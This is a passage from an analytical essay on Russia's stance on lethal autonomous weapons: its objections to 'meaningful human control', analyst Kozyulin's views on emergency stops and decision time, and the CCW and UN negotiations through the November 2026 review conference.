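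A very broad definition also causes problems if states ban everything it covers. Few navies would give up automatic guns that may have only seconds to stop a missile. Russia objects to putting existing highly automated systems in a special category that requires immediate bans, and to dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" ones. The ICRC avoids this problem by defining autonomous weapons broadly but proposing to ban only those that are unpredictable or target people. A sentry gun that selected and fired at people by itself would then be illegal, while a Harop used against radars could be legal within limits.

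Kozyulin calls a ban impossible but doesn't specify which definition he means. If he means Moscow's, his point about jamming is much weaker, because under such a ban armies could keep the loitering munitions that already work without a radio link.

### Russia's objection to "meaningful"

Russia agrees that people should control LAWS but rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2024 it called the concept inappropriate because such categories have "no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion. Malov argues that somebody would have to judge how much control is enough, and that this judgement would be arbitrary and states could use it to pursue their own interests.

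This objection has some merit. States have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" means, and a government could call its own weapons meaningfully controlled and its rival's not. But IHL, which Russia considers sufficient, already depends on similar judgements: civilian harm must not be "excessive" and precautions must be "feasible". "Meaningful" lacks the decades of legal practice behind those words, but states could define it more clearly if they wanted to.

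In its 2025 submission on military AI, Russia extended its objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Its case against "reliability" is particularly weak, because the first method of control it recommends in the same document is "increased reliability and fault tolerance".

Kozyulin doesn't share Moscow's dislike of the phrase "meaningful human control". He discussed "the meaningful human control problem" in 2018 and used the phrase as the heading of the slide with his 2026 conclusions on LAWS. He doesn't define it on the slide or suggest how much control would be enough.

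### Who sets the limits

Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, which need not be direct. In 2024 it listed eight ways to exercise it:

- making the weapon reliable and tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, over what area and on what scale it operates
- intervening in time and switching it off
- testing it in real operating conditions
- allowing only trained people to run it
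- controlling its production
- controlling its disposal

The ICRC also calls for several of these methods, including limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and people who can intervene and deactivate the weapon. But it would make the limits binding and keep most autonomous weapons away from civilians, while Russia would let each government choose from a list of methods. One army might let a radar-hunting munition search five square kilometres for 20 minutes, another might allow 5,000 square kilometres for six hours, and both could claim to have limited the weapon's area and duration.

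Some of the methods have little to do with the attack itself. Careful production makes a malfunction less likely, but it doesn't help a commander know whether a bus has just driven up beside the target. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* rejects the idea that human input at earlier stages can replace control when the weapon is in use. That seems right for decisions that depend on the situation, though early choices can still set useful outer limits.

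Kozyulin's conclusions from April 2026 closely follow the Russian model. He concludes that people should remain responsible for decisions at every stage of a weapon's life and should keep control, "possibly indirect", in whatever form each state prefers. He also concludes that operators must be able to stop a combat mission in an emergency.

Kozyulin is now firmer than his government on the emergency stop. In 2024 Russia wrote that the control system of LAWS should allow for intervention. A June working paper on military AI from the Russian Federation (2026) lists "timely intervention and deactivation" only among "possible methods" of control. That paper covers military AI in general, so it may not replace the 2024 position on LAWS.

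Even Russia's 2024 wording had a gap, because it allowed the intervention to come from a human operator "or the upper-level control system". If that system is software, one machine could satisfy the requirement by supervising another. Kozyulin's conclusion is better on this point because it gives operators the power to stop the mission.

### Responsibility without understanding

In 2026 Kozyulin insisted that responsibility must stay with people, a conclusion that is harder to reconcile with what he said earlier. At his seminar with Dustin Lewis, the PIR Center reported, he warned that people transfer to AI part of their powers, "and consequently a part of their responsibility". He added that experts doubted neural networks would ever be able to explain their choices to people.

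The two statements can both be true if the earlier one describes what happens in practice and the later one what the law should require. But then the law may hold people responsible for decisions they no longer really make. Russia expects the official who orders the use of LAWS to have "adequate knowledge and skills" about how they work. It also holds developers and manufacturers responsible for their decisions to develop and use the technology. An official can learn what a weapon's makers intended and how it did in tests, but if its software can't show why it picks a target, the official can't know what it will do in a situation the tests didn't include.

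The ICRC draws a stricter conclusion from the commander's responsibility. Since he doesn't know which strikes the weapon will make, he has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. He may be able to do that for half an hour over open sea, but hardly for six hours over a busy road network. The limits on area and time therefore largely determine whether he can meet his responsibility.

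### Three groups of threats

Kozyulin also worries about dangers other than the loss of control over weapons. In 2018 and again in his 2026 slides, he divided the threats from military AI into three groups.

- **Loss of human control over weapons.** Kozyulin mostly reports this fear instead of arguing for it. He attributes to campaigners, and to public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the view that fully autonomous weapons will probably break IHL and make it hard to identify who is liable.
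- **Damage to strategic stability.** A Soviet-American statement of June 1990 described relations as stable when neither side has an incentive to strike first. Kozyulin fears that AI will create such incentives. Fleets of robotic ships like the American Sea Hunter, for example, might track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A country that can no longer hide its submarines can't be sure of being able to retaliate, so in a crisis it has more reason to fire first.
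- **Shrinking decision time.** As AI takes over intelligence and command systems, events speed up and leaders have less time to think.

He also sees signs of a new arms race. By his figures, American spending on military research rose 129 per cent between 2010 and 2024, while the total military budget rose 26 per cent. The research figure includes everything from fighter aircraft to satellites, so it is rather weak evidence of a race in AI.

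His account of shrinking decision time is more original. He describes three American programmes that each automate part of a commander's work. Maven searches drone footage for targets, COMPASS tries to infer an opponent's intentions in conflicts short of war, and Diamond Shield is meant to send filtered data to commanders at every level. Each may help, since by Kozyulin's account analysts used to spend 80 per cent of their working time looking through images. But together they leave commanders with a picture of the battle that software has selected and options that software has prepared. In 2018 Kozyulin feared that people would end up with "just one button to press to approve decisions made by machines". He did not call this certain, and noted that satellites and other sensors also give earlier warning of threats.

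The one-button problem lies outside all three definitions of LAWS, because the person who presses the button takes part in the attack. The ICRC's definition explicitly excludes decision-support tools. SIPRI reports that some people want the GGE to cover these tools, citing software that helps choose targets. Russia, by contrast, recommends giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions, as one of its measures for reducing the risks of LAWS, while Kozyulin expects people to lose control when they use this kind of AI.

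### Jammed links and too little time

The emergency stop that Kozyulin requires in 2026 is a weaker safeguard than the approval button he warned about in 2018. An attack that needs approval can't start until somebody presses the button, but with an emergency stop it goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, so a distracted operator or a broken communications link leads to a strike.

Communication links with these weapons are likely to fail. Kozyulin himself says armies won't give up LAWS partly because of limited radio communication and electronic warfare, but a command to stop has to travel over the same links. Underwater weapons have this problem even when no enemy is interfering. His slides include Boeing's Orca, a robotic submarine of about 50 tonnes that can operate for 90 days and communicates acoustically under water. Sound carries far less data there than radio does in air, and an operator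 may be unable to reach the vessel quickly or at all.

This leaves Kozyulin with a dilemma. If operators must really be able to stop every mission, armies can't use LAWS where the enemy is jamming their links, which is where he thinks they need them most. If the weapon only has to have a stop function, even if the signal can't reach it, the requirement guarantees very little.

The ICRC recommends that weapons self-destruct or self-neutralise where necessary, and a loitering munition could do this after a few minutes without contact with its operator. But an enemy could then disarm it by jamming it, so armies would be tempted to set a long delay or leave out the shutdown. Fibre-optic drones avoid this problem, but only because people still pilot them. The attacks on civilians that Gerald Mako describes for the Lieber Institute also show that a stop button does not protect people when the operator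 wants to strike them.

Even with a working link, an operator may not have time to check every target. Kozyulin's slides describe a shift from several operators per drone to one operator running several drones. If one person supervises 20 munitions and needs 15 seconds to check a target, checking one target for each munition takes five minutes. If three munitions start to dive at the same time, at least two will probably strike before the operator has checked their targets. Adding operators would help, but it would also sacrifice some of the speed that Russia, in June 2026, called a main advantage of AI.

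Operators may also trust the machine too much. At the UN workshop for which Kozyulin wrote his 2019 paper, participants warned that people who work with AI tend to reject surprising or contradictory information, and that speed makes caution harder. An operator who has watched a system make 200 correct choices is unlikely to stop the next one on a vague suspicion.

Automated trading is a useful comparison. Kozyulin describes on his slides trading robots that can either alert a person or trade by themselves, with orders confirmed in about three milliseconds. In the same UN volume, Paul Scharre recalls that one such program malfunctioned at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the company's entire assets. Staff could presumably have switched it off, but a switch helps only once somebody understands what is going wrong. Regulators now rely on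 automatic circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre thinks states need something similar for military AI, because in war there are "no referees to call time out".

Kozyulin and Moscow have a good point that indirect control can work. A munition that may attack only radars, inside a fixed area, for 20 minutes and no more than once, needs neither a radio link nor a quick decision to stay within those limits. The limits can't be adjusted for something unexpected, such as an ambulance that parks beside the radar after launch. They cap the damage when nobody can intervene, but only if they are tight. Kozyulin, like Moscow, would let each state decide how tight to make them.

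## Russia and the talks from 2021 to 2026

Kozyulin and Russia also agree on where states should discuss LAWS. In his April 2026 slides, he concludes that the CCW is the "optimal" forum, a word Russia has used for years. The choice matters because Russia can block any decision in the CCW but has only one vote among 193 in the UN General Assembly.

### Why Moscow prefers the CCW

Kozyulin gives no reasons on the slide, and in 2019 he thought any forum would do for small steps. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) gives Moscow's reasons. It calls the CCW the "only optimal" forum because the GGE includes all the key states that research and use the technology, and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It also argues that talks elsewhere would make it harder to bring positions together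 in Geneva.

This argument has some merit, because a treaty that Russia, China and the United States refused to join wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Britain shares Russia's preference for the CCW, which it called "uniquely suited" to the subject in September 2026.

Russia doesn't insist on consensus everywhere. In 2019 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution to start work on a cybercrime convention, which passed by 79 votes to 60 over Western opposition. On LAWS it lacks the votes, so the consensus rule matters far more to it there.

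The consensus rule protects Russia only while other states stay in the CCW. If they wrote a treaty elsewhere, Russia could refuse to sign it but would still feel some of its effects. The American company Textron, for example, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them. Russia therefore has reason to allow enough progress in Geneva to keep supporters of a treaty from leaving.

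### Slow progress in Geneva, 2021 to 2025

Before the Sixth Review Conference, Russia opposed both a treaty and a moratorium in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It thought it premature even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct, and proposed that the GGE continue under a "discussion mandate".

The conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, gave Russia most of this. The GGE had failed to agree on any substantive recommendations, and the conference renewed it for 2022 to elaborate "possible measures" by consensus. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda, and delegates had to hold the session informally.

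In November 2023 the CCW's members went a little further and asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Supporters of a treaty could see these elements as the start of a draft, while Russia could expect them to end up in a political declaration.

The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from a disarmament group. Delegates skipped the general debate and scheduled two more GGE sessions for 2026 and a review conference for November of that year.

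### Votes in the General Assembly

Meanwhile, supporters of new rules had taken the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York. On 1 November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on LAWS. Kozyulin correctly gives the vote on a slide as 164 states in favour, five against and eight abstaining. Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted no, while China, Israel and Turkey were among those abstaining. The full Assembly then adopted this resolution and others like it by similar margins.

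| Resolution | Subject | Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | LAWS | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | LAWS | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 79/239 | Military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| 80/57 | LAWS | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted against all four resolutions. In 2023, in a statement Kozyulin quotes, its foreign ministry complained that the sponsors had ignored how LAWS could serve legitimate defence. In 2024 the ministry objected mainly to the forum. It accused the sponsors of trying to open a parallel track in New York under the pretext of inclusivity, and saw no "added value" in the informal consultations they proposed there. It also objected to "artificial deadlines", to the emphasis on ethics and human rights, and to the resolution's switching between "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethal autonomous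 weapons systems".

The complaint about terms is reasonable, but the one about inclusivity is weaker. Russia pointed out that states outside the CCW may attend the GGE, but they attend as observers and can't block a decision. More than sixty UN members are outside the CCW, and in the General Assembly their votes count as much as Russia's.

Kozyulin's slide on resolution 79/239 is much less reliable than his slide on the 2023 vote. He correctly describes 79/239 as a resolution on military AI. He says it affirms that IHL and human rights law apply to the subject. But the date he gives, 2 December 2024, is that of resolution 79/62 on LAWS. He also says 79/239 calls for treaty negotiations to finish by the end of 2026. That deadline came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and concerned autonomous weapons, not military AI in general.

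Kozyulin also gets the votes wrong on the slide, writing that the United States and Russia opposed the resolution, when only Russia and North Korea did. The United States voted against the LAWS resolution a year later, so he may have combined three texts.

Even the Russian objections on the slide seem to come from two debates. Moscow made the first objection, that the resolution undermines the GGE on LAWS, to the LAWS resolutions. The second, that it imposes standards of "responsible use", is a complaint about military AI that Russia repeated in its June 2026 working paper. That paper lists 78/241 and 79/62 as resolutions on LAWS and 79/239 as the one on military AI. Kozyulin's slide is not a reliable source for either resolution.

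### The experts' report of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory committee the following week. His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript that may contain small wording errors.

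The report describes what counts as a LAWS for the purposes of the CCW and affirms that IHL applies. It also requires human judgement and control, lists measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, and deals with responsibility. In den Bosch called this a "monumental result". The group recommended that the review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

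Austria was more critical. It told the committee that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had introduced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty and wanted a mandate to negotiate one, because it thought another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

Russia welcomed the report but drew the opposite conclusion. It still saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions" under a new mandate, which it promised to work constructively towards. Two months before the conference, Russia and Austria had both accepted the report but disagreed about its purpose.

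### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference was due to run from Monday 16 to Friday 20 November. Its first dispute was over whether observer organisations, including the European Union, could speak. On the eve of the opening, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting them take the floor.

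On Monday Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). As a result, the conference had to cancel some formal meetings, Farge reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia had earlier defended the GGE as open and inclusive, which makes this an awkward dispute for it to start. It may have had a genuine complaint about the EU's role, but the dispute took time from a conference of only five days.

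Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the main proposal, which was to start negotiating a legally binding protocol and finish by 2028. Around 100 states supported binding rules. About a dozen wanted to finish within one year.

Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and the most detailed account of it comes from an interested party. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text changed in these steps:

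- **Thursday evening.** All the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for disputed wording. Delegates had "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon.** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law and to develop further rules "where appropriate". Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
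- **Friday night.** Supporters of a treaty gave ground on its legal force. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday.** The draft was now to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
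- **By 3.30 a.m.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Either way, the refusal matches Russia's public request in September for a forum for discussions. Russia's objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is odder, because the CCW's full title contains almost the same phrase.

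News agencies confirm much of this account. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Russia repeatedly taking the floor on Friday to object and propose minor amendments. Farge reported that negotiators argued for hours overnight over a handful of words. But the claim that Russia rejected those particular words comes from Løvold, who says others told him this.

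The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. The United States had supported the General Assembly's 2023 resolution but voted against the one in 2025. Løvold says the United States and Russia both weakened the text during the week, though he attributes the last objections to Russia alone. If he is right, supporters might have kept the word "negotiate" had Russia not resisted. They probably still wouldn't have obtained a commitment to a treaty, because an American objection would have been enough to block it.

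### What states agreed to

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant achievement and proof that diplomacy could still deliver results in a divided world. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, he said the coming work would establish which weapons IHL should prohibit and which ones states could regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry described the decision as a mandate to start drafting, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

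Campaigners saw the outcome as two more years of delay. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

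The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The GGE was told to elaborate measures in 2021 and to formulate elements of an instrument in 2023, and states have now promised to elaborate the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty, since Russia's cybercrime resolution used it and led to a binding convention in 2024. But that resolution specified a convention as the goal, while the LAWS mandate refers only to an instrument, so Russia or the United States can still insist in 2028 that it remain a political document.

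Thöni's description of the task is also compatible with Russia's view, because Moscow could accept a list of weapons that IHL already prohibits without accepting any new prohibition. Løvold recommends that states wanting more than this leave the CCW. Some former military officials also think states should be ready to consider another process, so Russia may have made its preferred forum less secure by weakening the text.

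### Great-power identity

Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, argues that Russia's view of itself as a great power guides its position, whereas Moscow gives legal reasons. In *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), she studied what Russia said and submitted at CCW meetings from 2014 to 2022. In her account, Russia wants a world with several centres of power instead of one led by the West, and wants others to recognise it as an equal in writing the rules.

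The legal argument doesn't explain why Russia cares so much about the forum, because if existing law is sufficient, it is sufficient wherever states discuss it. A desire for recognition as an equal does explain it. In the CCW, states can't adopt a text without Russia's agreement, whereas in the General Assembly a large majority can outvote it.

Her explanation also fits what Russia has said since her study. In June 2026 Russia called the REAIM summits "destructive". These conferences on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. Russia complained that a narrow circle of countries was using them to prepare standards to impose on everyone else, and that these standards would leave those countries free to act while holding back technology in "undesirable" ones. This complaint is more about who writes the rules than about what IHL requires. A similar concern could explain the quarrel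 over the EU's right to speak.

Identity explains less about why Russia opposes binding rules. The United States and Israel oppose them too, and neither is trying to weaken Western leadership. A simpler explanation is that all three develop autonomous weapons and want to keep their options open. Military interest probably accounts for most of Russia's opposition to a treaty, and Nadibaidze's argument is more useful for understanding how Russia opposes one. The argument also suggests that Russia would resist a treaty Western states drafted among themselves, even if its terms did Russia little harm.

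### Kozyulin's tone and Moscow's

Kozyulin writes about other forums more neutrally than his government does. His slides describe REAIM in its own terms, as a platform for discussing the opportunities and risks of military AI. He says its 2026 meeting in A Coruña, Spain, moved from general declarations towards standards and procedures and emphasised meaningful human control. He lists Russia's objections to the military AI resolution under a separate heading, without endorsing them.

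Kozyulin was also less satisfied with the state of the talks. In October 2025, the *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025) had praised the GGE's "substantive work" and called the group the best platform for the subject. In April 2026, according to the PIR Center, Kozyulin saw "a certain stagnation" in international discussion. He hoped that the CCW could become an optimal forum, which is more cautious than the claim on his slide. The PIR Center's summary is roughly translated, so the slide is better evidence of his view on the forum. He made the remark about stagnation five months before the GGE agreed on its report, and the report shows that the talks weren't completely stuck.

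Kozyulin and Russia differ most clearly on new law. Kozyulin treats the need for binding rules as an open question. Russia also wants to study how existing law applies, which it called a "promising topic" in June. But it considered discussion of prohibitions premature until states had agreed on basic terms, and in September it repeated that it saw no case for additional restrictions. The November mandate, like Kozyulin, leaves open the need for binding rules, and states have until 2028 to settle what the instrument will contain and whether it will bind them.
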